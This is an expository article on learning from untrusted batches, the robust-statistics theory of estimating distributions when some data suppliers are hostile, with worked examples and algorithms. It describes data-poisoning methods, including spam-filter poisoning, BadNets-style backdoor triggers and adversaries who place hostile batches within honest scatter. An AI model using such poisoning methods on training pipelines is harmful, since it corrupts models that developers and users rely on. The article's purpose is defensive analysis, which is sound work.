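# Learning from untrusted batches as a model of compromised data vendors and sources

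## Data suppliers, poisoning and the vocabulary of corrupted data

Learning from untrusted batches is a problem in statistics and machine-learning theory in which a learning algorithm receives data in batches, each from one source. An adversary controls some of the sources and can put anything into their batches. The task is to infer what the honest data look like without knowing which sources are honest. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) introduced the problem. Its follow-up, *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), uses the example of crowdsourcing, in which many users each supply a batch too small to learn from alone, and some of the users are malicious. The same mathematics appears to fit a company that trains a model on data from outside suppliers, any of whom may be hostile or hacked.

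### How training data reach a developer

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the stated goals are transparency and helping people exercise their copyright and data-protection rights. The summaries also give outsiders a rough view of the supply chain. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets, including the web archive Common Crawl and specialized sets from the hosting platforms GitHub and HuggingFace. It also lists commercially licensed text and images, private datasets from other third parties, pages from the company's own crawler, user data, synthetic data, and scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts.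 It doesn't name the private suppliers, so outsiders can't tell how many there are.

People supply data too. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for the same model, Anthropic describes workers engaged through "data work platforms" who choose between model answers and probe the model for unsafe behavior. The 2025 card for the earlier Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, mentions data-labeling services and paid contractors as sources of training data.

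Three ways of obtaining outside data matter most for what follows. A developer can license a finished corpus from a vendor. It can send items to a labeling firm, which returns judgments made by workers the developer may never meet. It can also download a public dataset, perhaps from a mirror, which is a copy hosted by someone other than the original publisher.

A *source*, or supplier, is whoever hands over a set of records, and a *batch* is all the records from one source. What counts as one source can be unclear. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a chain in which data owners pass raw data to a data provider, who processes it into the dataset that a model trainer uses. Owners and providers can each insert bad records. A vendor that merges the text of 500 websites is therefore one source if the developer sees a single delivery, but 500 sources if the vendor also passes on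 where each record came from.

### What a poisoner wants

Data poisoning is an attack on training in which someone who controls part of the training data inserts or alters records to change the resulting model. This is close to the definition given by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

Some attackers only want to make a model perform worse. An early attack of this type, on spam filters, used training emails that were labeled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter began to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate messages. NIST calls this an *availability* attack because it makes the model useless to everyone. A developer who monitors ordinary accuracy figures will usually notice it.

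Other attackers want one chosen misbehavior from a model that otherwise works. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a few inputs and changes the model's answer on those. A *backdoor* ties the misbehavior to a trigger. In BadNets (2017), which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Duddu and colleagues note that a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs. This matters for the theory because its guarantees mostly concern average error.

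Suppliers also differ in which parts of the data they control. A vendor of raw text that the developer labels in-house controls only the inputs, and NIST calls poisoning under that restriction *clean-label*. A labeling firm controls only the labels. The adversary in the theory of untrusted batches controls both.

### Distributions and the distance between them

Suppose a developer wants to sort customers' messages, of which 50% are complaints, 30% are questions and 20% are praise. These three probabilities form a *distribution* over k = 3 categories. A record is an *independent draw* from it if its category follows those probabilities regardless of the other records' categories, like repeated rolls of one loaded die. A supplier who fills an order for 1,000 messages with 100 real ones, each copied ten times, has not made 1,000 independent draws, even if the proportions are right. In papers,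 "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) means that records are independent draws from one distribution.

Now take a second supplier, whose customers are happier: 40% complaints, 30% questions, 30% praise. How far apart are the two? The *L1 distance* adds up the differences category by category: 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Here "the message is praise" has probability 0.2 under one and 0.3 under the other, no event does better, and so the total variation distance is 0.1. For distributions over a list of categories it is always half the L1 distance. (Many papers state their errors in one and many in the other, which is a reliable source of stray factors of two.)

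Total variation distance can also be read as the smallest fraction of records that must be changed to turn one distribution into another, which is why it appears so often in work on corrupted data. *Robust Statistics*, a set of lecture notes by Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), also defines it through pairs of draws, one from each distribution, as the smallest probability of disagreement that any way of pairing them can achieve. Their example is a fair coin and a coin that lands heads slightly more often. If the flips are paired so that they agree wherever possible, they disagree only on the excess heads. For the two suppliers, a distance of 0.1 means that changing one message in ten from complaint to praise turns the first mix into the second.

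Honest suppliers will rarely match the target distribution exactly. The *honest deviation*, η, is the largest total variation distance from the target that an honest source may have. With the first mix as the target, the happier supplier counts as honest at η = 0.1 but not at η = 0.05.

### Two ways to corrupt a dataset

Start with a single dataset of n records, with no division by source, and write α for the share of bad records.

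In *Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each record independently has probability α of being replaced by a draw from a distribution Q chosen by the adversary. If P is the honest distribution, the learner receives independent draws from the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. With 1,000 records and α = 0.05, about 50 are bad, but the count varies and the adversary cannot choose which ones. A web crawl in which one page in twenty happens to be spam is roughly like this.

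In *strong contamination*, the adversary chooses which records to corrupt. All n records are first drawn honestly. The adversary, which has unlimited computing power and knows which algorithm the learner will run, then reads them all and replaces any αn of them with anything it likes before the learner receives the data. If 50 of the 1,000 messages are in Portuguese, a strong adversary with α = 0.05 can replace all 50, and no learner could tell from the data that Portuguese customers exist. Huber contamination at the same rate would replace only two or three of the 50 on average.

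Papers use these names differently. Hopkins and colleagues give "Huber contamination" as another name for the strong model, though the term usually refers only to the mixture. They split the weaker kind into an "oblivious" version, in which the adversary handles each record separately, and an "additive mixture" like the formula above. They rank the models in the usual order, with strong contamination the hardest for the learner and the mixture the easiest.

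### What counts as learning

Some tasks involve estimating the distribution itself, such as the shares of complaints, questions and praise, to within a small total variation distance. In classification, the goal is to find a rule for assigning labels, and *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct") is the standard account of what it means to find a good one.

The learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, a set of candidate rules. An example is the set of spam filters of the form "call it spam if it has more than t links", with one rule for each t. Every rule has a true error rate, or *risk*, on the distribution of messages, and some value of t has the lowest. The class is PAC-learnable if, for any excess error τ > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, a large enough sample ensures that the learner's chosen rule has risk within τ of the best rule's, with probability at least 1 − δ. *On the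 Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) uses this version, usually called "agnostic" because no rule in the class needs to be perfect. For τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with a large enough sample, the learner's threshold has risk within one percentage point of the best threshold's in at least 95 runs out of 100, on average.

A related property is *uniform convergence*, which means that on a large enough sample, the measured error rate is close to the true error rate for every rule in the class at once. It is then safe to pick the threshold that did best on the sample, because no threshold can look good by luck alone.

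The sample size needed depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The link-counting rules can label a single message either way, depending on t. But if one message has 2 links and another has 5, no threshold labels the first as spam and the second as not spam, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "spam if the number of links lies between a and b" can produce any labeling of two messages with different counts. With three, they cannot label the messages with the fewest and most links as spam without also labeling the middle one as spam, so their VC dimension is 2.

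### Counting bad records or bad sources

Let ten suppliers deliver 1,000 messages each, and suppose a tenth of the data is bad. That sentence describes two quite different situations.

An adversary whose budget is counted in records can put its 1,000 bad messages anywhere. It might place 100 in each of the ten deliveries, which leaves no supplier cleaner than any other. An adversary whose budget is counted in sources controls all of one delivery and cannot touch the other nine. The first adversary can imitate the second by putting all its bad messages in one delivery, but the second cannot spread its messages across all ten. At equal shares, the adversary limited to whole sources is therefore weaker.

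A learner can exploit that weakness only if it keeps the batches separate. *Pooling* means merging all the batches into one dataset and discarding the source of each record. After pooling, the learner has 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them bad, and again faces strong contamination of a single dataset.

The *hostile share*, ε, is the fraction of sources whose whole batch the adversary can choose, so ε = 0.1 when the adversary controls one supplier in ten. Most of the theory assumes *whole-source corruption*, meaning that a source is either untouched or entirely under the adversary's control. Real suppliers can also be partly corrupted. The *within-source corruption*, α, is the corrupted fraction of a source's batch, so α = 0.02 for a vendor whose scraper picked up 20 poisoned pages among 1,000.

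When does the adversary pick its sources? Konstantinov and colleagues define two answers.

A *fixed-set adversary* controls a set of sources that is fixed before any data is drawn. Their example is a joint project in which hackers have already compromised an unknown but fixed set of the parties. The hackers may coordinate, and under the formal definition they may even read every honest batch before writing their own, but they cannot switch to other parties. If they broke into two of the ten vendors last year, they control the deliveries from those same two this year, whatever the other eight deliveries contain.

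A *flexible-set adversary* sees all the batches before choosing which ones to replace, up to its budget. A malicious insider with access to the storage where deliveries arrive would fit this model. This is a realistic threat. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American and allied partners, warns about both third-party data that are bad on arrival and data that lack protection after they arrive.

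An insider who sees the batches before choosing which to replace can bias the data even without writing a false record. If each batch has only 20 messages, half of them complaints on average, one honest batch might have 7 complaints and another 13 by chance. An insider allowed to replace two of the ten batches can remove the two with the most complaints, so the eight remaining honest batches understate the true rate.

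Konstantinov and colleagues extend the PAC definition to this setting. Once each batch is large enough, a single learner must come within τ of the best rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, against every adversary who controls fewer than half of the sources. The number of sources can stay small and constant while the batches grow, which suits a developer with a dozen vendors better than one with a million anonymous contributors.

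### Notation

The papers use different symbols for the same quantities, so n in one paper may be k in another. The table gives one set of symbols and the equivalents in three of the papers. A dash means that the paper's basic setting has no such quantity.

| Symbol | Meaning | *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* | *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* | Konstantinov and colleagues |
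|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | number of batches, one per source | m | N | N |
| n | number of records in each batch | k | k | m |
| ε | hostile share: fraction of sources whose whole batch the adversary may choose | ε | ε | α |
| η | honest deviation: largest total variation distance between an honest source and the target | η | ω | – |
| α | within-source corruption: fraction of hostile records in an otherwise honest batch | – | – | – |
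| k | number of categories of a discrete distribution | n | n | – |

d stands for the dimension of the data when records are vectors of numbers, and for the VC dimension when the task is classification. Konstantinov and colleagues also use k for the number of sources that the adversary leaves alone, and ε for the excess error, which is written τ above.

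## The untrusted-batches model and its five assumptions

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant, uses phone keyboards as a motivating example. A company wants to know which words people mean when they type a certain misspelling. No single phone supplies enough examples, so the company has to combine data from millions of phones. Users differ, for example in the width of their fingers, and a few may be saboteurs. Qiao and Valiant cite the "Google bombing" that made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure" in 2006, and they think it likely that groups would try something similar on autocorrect.

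### The problem

The learner has to estimate an unknown distribution p over k categories from N batches, one from each source, with at least n records per batch. At least (1 − ε)N sources are honest, and each of these draws its records independently from its own distribution, which is within total variation distance η of p. An adversary writes the remaining batches after reading the honest ones.

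This is a fixed-set adversary, but later papers change the rule for which batches are hostile. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) allows a flexible-set adversary and still gives a best possible error of order ε/√n. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) assumes each batch is hostile independently with probability ε, which is Huber contamination applied to whole batches.

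### Why nothing rescues pooled data

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, use two candidate distributions, (1, 0) and (1 − ε, ε), to explain the limits of pooling. If ε = 0.1 and the categories are complaints and praise, the honest messages are either all complaints or 90% complaints and 10% praise.

If every honest message is a complaint, an adversary who controls a tenth of the records can fill them with praise. If the honest mix is 90% complaints and 10% praise, the adversary can copy that mix. The developer sees 90% complaints and 10% praise in both cases, however many records it buys. The L1 distance between the two honest mixes is 2ε = 0.2, so any single answer is at least ε = 0.1 away from one of them. The developer's best answer is 95% complaints, which is 0.1 away from both.

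This example follows from a general rule, stated in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), that an adversary who controls a share ε of the data can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε).

Now suppose the same messages arrive in batches of 100, each marked with its source. If every honest message is a complaint, at least nine batches in ten contain no praise. If honest messages are 90% complaints and 10% praise, an honest batch contains no praise with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. An adversary who controls a tenth of the batches cannot make the two cases look alike.

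When batches are large, a crude method works. Given three batches, one of them hostile, Jain and Orlitsky suggest averaging the two that lie closest together. With k categories and n records per batch, an honest batch has an expected L1 error of about √(2(k − 1)/(πn)), or 0.036 for three categories and 1,000 records, and the average has a similar error. But this method needs n to be much larger than k. Qiao and Valiant wanted to combine batches that are too small to be useful alone, such as fifty words from a phone when the vocabulary runs to thousands.

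### The main result and its limit

For ε below 1/900, Qiao and Valiant gave an algorithm whose estimate has L1 error

O(η + ε/√n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, from N = O((k + n + log(1/δ))/ε²) batches. The O hides constant factors. The number of categories affects how many batches the learner needs, but it doesn't appear in the error.

They also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. For any ε below 1/2 and η below 1/4, no algorithm can guarantee an L1 error below 2η + ε/√(2n) with probability greater than 1/2, even with infinitely many batches. (The factor of 2 appears because η is a total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance.) Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, state the same limit in total variation distance as η + ε/(2√(2n)), compared with ε/2 for pooled data.

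Larger batches shrink the ε term but not the η term. If all the honest sources are biased in the same direction by η, no amount of their data will reveal it. The two terms are equal when n = (ε/η)², so with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, batches much larger than 100 records help little.

Having finitely many batches also adds ordinary sampling error. Chhor and Sentenac (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy*, give the full rate for η = 0 as ε/√n + √(k/(Nn)), up to a factor of √log(1/ε). For N = 1,000 suppliers with n = 100 messages each, k = 3 categories and ε = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.005, ignoring constants. Adding more suppliers reduces only the second term.

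Taken literally, the 2017 theorem is far from practical. At ε = 1/900, with three categories and batches of 100, the formula for N gives 83 million sources, before multiplying by the hidden constant. A phone maker might have that many sources, but a company with a dozen data vendors does not. The error bound also has a large constant. The proof gives a total variation error of up to 6η + 120ε/√n, while plain pooled frequencies, given enough data, are off by at most about η + ε. The proven guarantee therefore beats pooling only when √n exceeds 120, which means more than 14,400 records per batch. The ε/√n term is the important part of the result, and the constants reflect a convenient proof. Qiao and Valiant note that they could relax the 1/900 slightly at the expense of readability.

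### Where the square root comes from

A batch of n records is a single draw from the *n-fold product* of its source's distribution, meaning the distribution over sequences of n independent records. An adversary with a share ε of the sources controls a share ε of these draws. The general rule about indistinguishable distributions therefore implies that the adversary can hide the difference between P and Q only if their n-fold products are within about ε of each other.

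The distance between the products grows with the number of samples. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time have a total variation distance of 0.01. In 100 tosses they average 50 and 51 heads, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the extra head is hard to notice. The distance between the 100-fold products is about 0.08. In 10,000 tosses they average 5,000 and 5,100 heads, with a standard deviation of about 50. The averages are now two standard deviations apart, and the distance between the products is about 0.68.

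The gap between the averages grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n. The distance between the products is therefore about √n times the distance between P and Q, until it approaches its maximum of 1. If the products must be within ε of each other, P and Q can be at most about ε/√n apart.

Qiao and Valiant proved this in both directions. If two distributions are at least γ apart, for some γ below 1/(15√n), their n-fold products are at least γ√n/15 apart. For two coins with heads probabilities (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2, the products are at most γ√(2n) apart. The second proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that adds up over independent draws. Each toss contributes at most 4γ², so n tosses contribute at most 4γ²n. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, which gives √(2γ²n) = γ√(2n).

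Nearly fair coins are the adversary's best case. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula, correct up to constants, in which the distance grows by a factor of about √n for nearly fair coins and by up to n for coins that almost never land heads. A coin that never lands heads and one that does so 1% of the time are also 0.01 apart, but their 100-fold products are 0.63 apart, because a single head rules out the first coin. The complaints-and-praise pair is of this kind. Every method that uses pooled data fails on it, but it is about the easiest pair to tell apart in batches.

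### Two worlds that look the same

To prove the lower bound, Qiao and Valiant construct two worlds in which the learner sees the same data. For example, with η = 0, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the honest coin lands heads with probability 0.4965 in world A and 0.5035 in world B. The gap is ε/√(2n), or about 0.007, so the two worlds' distributions of an honest 100-toss batch are at most ε apart.

Let M be the distribution that gives each sequence of 100 tosses the larger of its probabilities in the two worlds, scaled down so that the total is 1. The products are so close that little scaling is needed, and M gives every sequence at least 0.9 times its probability in either world. Honest batches make up nine-tenths of the total, so their contribution to a sequence's overall probability never exceeds its probability under M, and the adversary can use its tenth to supply the difference. It mostly submits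 sequences with many heads in world A and mostly sequences with few heads in world B.

The learner sees draws from M in both worlds, so more batches only help it estimate M more precisely. Any heads probability it reports is off by at least 0.0035 in one of the worlds.

We can account for η by leaving the data unchanged and moving the two targets outward, to 0.4965 − η and 0.5035 + η. The honest sources are within η of their target, so they still count as honest, and the unavoidable error grows by η.

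### The subset-by-subset algorithm

The algorithm reduces a problem about k categories to many problems about coins. For a given subset of the categories, such as questions and praise, it labels a record "heads" if its category is in the subset, counts the heads in each batch, and makes a histogram of the N counts. The honest batches contribute a mixture of binomial distributions (the distributions of the number of heads in n tosses) whose heads probabilities all lie within η of the true one. Hostile batches make up at most a fraction ε of the histogram.

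The algorithm slides a window of width 4η along the range from 0 to 1. At each position it solves a linear program to check whether some mixture of binomials with heads probabilities inside the window comes within 2ε of the histogram. It stops at the first window that passes and reports its midpoint.

A window can't pass if its midpoint is off by more than 3η + 60ε/√n. With enough batches, the true mixture is within 1.5ε of the histogram, so a passing window's mixture is less than 4ε from the true one. But if the midpoint were off by that much, the heads probabilities in the two mixtures would be separated by at least 60ε/√n. A version of the product bound for mixtures would then put the mixtures at least 60ε/15 = 4ε apart, which is a contradiction. That bound only holds for separations below 1/(15√n), so 60ε has to be less than 1/15, which gives the condition ε < 1/900.

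Total variation distance is the largest error on any event, so the algorithm repeats the procedure for every subset of the categories. A linear program then finds a distribution that agrees with all the estimates. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of categories, from 8 for three categories to more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Qiao and Valiant also gave an algorithm for η = 0 whose running time is exponential in the batch size rather than in the number of categories. Polynomial-time algorithms followed in 2019.

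A developer who ran the subset algorithm would have to supply ε and η in advance. The algorithm would return a distribution but no list of hostile suppliers, because it does not determine which batches are bad.

### A coin example

If each honest source tosses a fair coin 100 times, and a tenth of the batches are hostile and consist entirely of heads, the pooled mean is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which is 0.05 above the true mean.

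If the batches are kept separate, the mean of an honest batch has standard deviation √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so a batch of all heads is ten standard deviations out and any sensible rule removes it. A more careful adversary submits batches with 60 heads, only two standard deviations out. About 3% of honest batches have at least that many, so no single such batch is strong evidence of tampering. But these batches shift the overall mean by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 10,000 tosses per batch, the standard deviation is 0.005, and hostile batches two standard deviations out shift the mean by 0.001. Jain and Orlitsky build their algorithm on the observation that a hostile batch can do much damage only if it stands out.

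The lower bound for n = 100 is only 0.0035, even though this adversary achieves a shift of 0.01, because reporting 60 heads every time is still easy to detect. Out of 1,000 batches, about 10 honest ones would have exactly 60 heads, and the 100 hostile ones would add an obvious spike to the histogram. The adversary in the two-worlds proof avoids a spike by spreading its batches over different head counts, which limits it to a smaller shift.

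### The five assumptions

The result depends on four assumptions about the sources and one about what counts as success.

1. *The learner knows which source each record came from.* The algorithm needs this to count heads batch by batch. Without it the data are pooled, and the error goes back from order ε/√n to order ε. Knowing the source is also useless if each source supplies a single record. Kamath and colleagues point out that for n = 1 the raw frequencies, hostile records included, are already as good an estimate as any.

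2. *Honest sources draw independently from nearly the same distribution.* "Nearly the same" keeps η small. Independence is what makes the means of honest batches cluster so tightly, and it is easy to lose, since records from one website or one writer tend to resemble each other. If every two records in a batch have correlation ρ, the variance of the batch mean is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. With ρ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that is about 101 times. The standard deviation is then 0.05 instead of 0.005, the same as for 100 independent tosses, and hostile batches have ten times as much room to hide. A developer who assumed independence and rejected everything more than two standard deviations out would throw away roughly 84% of the honest batches.

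3. *Fewer than half of the sources are hostile.* Suppose five suppliers out of ten deliver tosses of a fair coin and the other five deliver tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The batches separate perfectly into two groups, and nothing in them shows which group is honest. Every proof in this setting needs the honest group to be the larger one. Without a majority, the learner can fall back on *list-decodable learning*, where it returns a short list of answers, one of which is good. It can also use *trusted reference data*, a small set of records that it knows to be clean. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, consider records that each have a known probability of corruption. Estimation is impossible in general if all those probabilities are at least 1/2, but a few trusted records can make it possible again.

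4. *Honest batches contain no hostile records.* This is whole-source corruption, and it guarantees that most of the histogram is clean. Suppose instead that the adversary can corrupt each record in every batch with probability α. It can then replay the complaints-and-praise trick inside each batch, turning (1, 0) into (1 − α, α). Every batch looks the same in both cases, so comparing batches achieves nothing and the L1 error is at least α for one of the two. At α = 0.02 that limit is 0.02 for any n, while ε/√n at ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000 is 0.001. Knowing the corruption rates doesn't necessarily help. For bounded data, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that a learner can do about as well as possible by averaging only the records whose corruption rate is below some cutoff. If every supplier's rate is 2%, there is no cleaner group to select.

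5. *Success means small average error.* The proof controls total variation distance, which limits the absolute error on every event but says little about the relative error on rare ones. Suppose 0.1% of customers' messages report fraud, batches have 100 messages, and a tenth of the suppliers are hostile. Each hostile supplier includes exactly one fraud report and is otherwise honest. About 9% of honest batches also contain exactly one, so none of the hostile batches looks odd. The apparent fraud rate rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. By the theorem's measure that is an error of 0.0009, which is excellent, and yet the estimate for fraud is nearly double the truth. Likewise, a classifier whose backdoor trigger appears in one input in a thousand can get all of those inputs wrong and still be 99.9% accurate.

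## Algorithms that find and remove hostile batches

Qiao and Valiant's algorithm solves a separate problem for every subset of the categories, which makes it impractical even for a vocabulary of fifty words. In November 2019, two groups independently published algorithms that run in polynomial time. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm deletes suspicious batches and pools the rest. The algorithm in Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, searches for a large collection of batches whose statistics could all have come from honest sources.

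### Why a single batch proves little

Dropping the batches that lie far from the overall distribution doesn't work when there are many categories, because every batch is far from it. Suppose a language has 10,000 equally common words and each source sends 50 of them. At least 9,950 words are missing from each batch, so its L1 distance from the true distribution is at least 2(1 − 50/10,000) = 1.99, and the largest possible distance is 2. Jain and Orlitsky use uniform distributions like this one to show that even a learner who already knew the true distribution often couldn't tell an honest batch from one drawn from a very different distribution.

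The batch looks so bad because of one subset, the 50 words that happen to appear in the batch. Their total probability is 1 in the batch but 0.005 in the true distribution. Every honest batch has a subset like this, but the subsets differ, so the errors mostly cancel when the learner averages many batches.

The learner can fix a subset before looking at the data, such as the 5,000 words in the first half of the dictionary. The share of an honest batch that falls in this subset averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07. As in the coin example, hostile batches can do much damage only if their shares stand out from this scatter, so the learner has to compare all the batches on one subset at a time.

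### Scoring and deleting

For a given subset, Jain and Orlitsky's filter computes the share of each batch that falls in the subset. It uses the median of the N shares in place of the subset's true probability, which the learner doesn't know. With enough batches, at most a sixth of the honest batches have shares more than √(ln 6/n) from the true probability. Even at ε = 0.4, these and the hostile batches together make up no more than 0.6/6 + 0.4 = 0.5 of the total, so the median is also within √(ln 6/n) of the true probability.

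Each batch then gets a *corruption score*, which is zero if the batch's share lies within 3√(ln(6e/ε)/n) of the median and the squared distance from the median otherwise. With enough batches, the scores of the honest batches on any one subset add up to at most κ = εN·ln(6e/ε)/n.

As long as the total score on the subset is at least 20κ, the filter keeps deleting batches, choosing each at random with probability proportional to its score. Honest batches account for at most κ of that total, so each deleted batch is hostile with probability at least 0.95.

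Suppose there are 1,000 batches of 10,000 records each, ε = 0.1, and a subset whose true probability is 0.5, and all 100 hostile batches report 0.8. Honest shares have a standard deviation of 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.068, so honest batches score zero. Each hostile batch scores about 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of about 9, while 20κ is about 1.02. The filter deletes 89 hostile batches and stops with 11 left. Those 11 shift the pooled estimate by 0.0036, compared with 0.03 before filtering.

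Over a whole run, the filter very probably removes less than a fraction ε/6 of the honest batches, which is fewer than 15 of the 900 here. The filter keeps any hostile batch that stays inside the threshold, which matters most for rare categories.

### Finding the subset without listing them all

There are 2^k subsets, so the filter needs a quick way to find one on which hostile batches have distorted the estimate. Unusually large variation between batches is a clue, but some subsets vary more than others even when every batch is honest. With honest data, the variance of the shares is 0.25/n for a subset of probability 0.5 and 0.0099/n for one of probability 0.01. An attack could therefore quintuple the variance on the rarer subset and still leave it well below the normal variance on the more common one.

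Jain and Orlitsky instead compare two estimates of the variance. One is the actual variance of the shares across batches. The other is the variance predicted if every record came independently from the pooled distribution, which is r(1 − r)/n, where r is the pooled share. The two nearly agree on honest data. In the example with 100 hostile batches, the actual variance is about 0.0081 and the predicted variance is about 0.000025. Hostile batches change the predicted variance only through the mean, which they shift much less than the squared distances.

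The filter arranges this comparison as a k × k matrix. It computes the actual covariances of the category frequencies across batches and subtracts the covariances expected under the pooled distribution. The variance gap for any subset of categories is the sum of the matrix entries whose row and column both belong to the subset.

Finding the subset with the largest gap is still a hard combinatorial problem, but an approximate answer is enough. Each category is assigned +1 if it is in the subset and −1 if it is not. Every row of the matrix sums to zero, so the gap equals a quarter of an expression in these signs. An algorithm by Noga Alon and Assaf Naor replaces the signs with unit vectors, which turns the search into a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization over matrices that computers can solve in polynomial time. Grothendieck's inequality limits how much this replacement can increase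 the maximum. A randomized step then converts the vectors back into signs, giving a subset whose gap is at least 0.56 times the largest.

The filter alternates between finding a subset and deleting batches. When the subset it finds has a small gap, no other subset can have a large one, so the filter stops and returns the pooled frequencies of the remaining batches.

### The proven constant and the simulations

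For ε up to 0.4, Jain and Orlitsky guarantee an L1 error of at most

100·ε·√(log(1/ε)/n)

when all honest sources share one distribution. They need a number of batches of order k/(ε² log(1/ε)), and the failure probability shrinks exponentially in k. An honest deviation of η adds a term of order η. The required number of batches no longer grows with the batch size, as it did in Qiao and Valiant's theorem. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives 130 sources for three categories and 8,700 for 200 categories, before a hidden constant. With fewer batches, but still many more than there are categories, ordinary sampling error takes over.

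The constant of 100 is a problem. No method that uses pooled data can guarantee an L1 error below ε, so the filter's guarantee improves on that limit only if 100·√(log(1/ε)/n) is below 1. At ε = 0.1 this takes more than 23,000 records per batch. The version of the theorem that Jain and Orlitsky actually prove has ln(6e/ε) in place of log(1/ε), which raises the figure to about 51,000. (Plain pooled frequencies can be off by 2ε in L1, and the proven guarantee beats that from about 12,700 records, not much sooner than Qiao and Valiant's does.)

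The filter's own settings are just as loose, which makes them impractical. For ε = 0.1 and batches of 100 coin tosses, the threshold is 0.68. If the honest coin is fair, a batch of 100 heads is only 0.5 from the median, so it scores zero.

Jain and Orlitsky chose the parameters with a small simulation and then tested the filter on synthetic data, averaging ten trials per setting. They compared it with plain pooling and with an "oracle" that is given the list of hostile batches and ignores them. The hostile batches came from a single wrong distribution. The filter easily caught batches from a distribution very different from the true one, and batches from a very similar one did little harm, so Jain and Orlitsky tried several distances and reported the worst result for their own method.

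With 1,000 records per batch and 40% of the batches hostile, the filter nearly matched the oracle across the numbers of categories tested, while plain pooling did worse by an order of magnitude or more. In another experiment, with 200 categories and 80,000 honest batches, the filter's error grew roughly in proportion to the hostile share ε but stayed small up to a share of 0.49. With the hostile share at 0.4 and the total fixed at 50 million records, the error fell roughly as 1/√n as the batch size n increased. Adding batches kept improving the oracle, but the filter's error levelled off, as the lower bound of order ε/√n implies. The algorithm ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop.

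At ε = 0.4 and n = 1,000 the proven bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because no two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1. The filter performs far better than its proof guarantees, at least against the simulated adversary. But the theorem covers every adversary, and the simulated one was fairly simple. It drew all its hostile batches from one distribution, whereas the adversary in Qiao and Valiant's lower bound chooses each batch so that the whole collection looks honest.

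### Using higher moments

Chen and colleagues use a bound on how much honest batches vary. For any subset of outcomes, the fraction of an honest batch that falls in the subset differs from the subset's true probability, and the average t-th power of that difference is at most about (t/n)^(t/2) for even t up to n. Their algorithm looks for (1 − ε)N batches that satisfy such a bound on every subset at once.

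A short calculation shows why this limits the damage. Suppose a share ε of the chosen batches is hostile and each lies a distance D from the truth. They contribute εD^t to the average t-th power, so D can be at most about ε^(−1/t)·√(t/n). They then shift the mean by εD, or about

ε^(1−1/t)·√(t/n).

A larger t gives a tighter limit, because a few distant batches stand out more in high powers. Setting t = log(1/ε) reduces the error to order ε√(log(1/ε)/n), the same rate as Jain and Orlitsky's.

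Searching directly for such a collection means solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is NP-hard in general. The *sum-of-squares* method relaxes the problem by using a semidefinite program to find a "pseudodistribution" over solutions rather than an actual solution. The pseudodistribution assigns an average to every polynomial up to some degree. These averages obey rules that real averages obey, such as never being negative for a square. If a proof that every solution is accurate uses only low-degree steps based on these rules, it also applies to the pseudodistribution, and the algorithm can compute an accurate estimate from it.

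The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed t of at least 4. But if t grows with log(1/ε), both the running time and the number of batches become polynomial in k^(log(1/ε)). With k = 1,000 categories and ε = 0.01, k^(log(1/ε)) is more than 10¹³.

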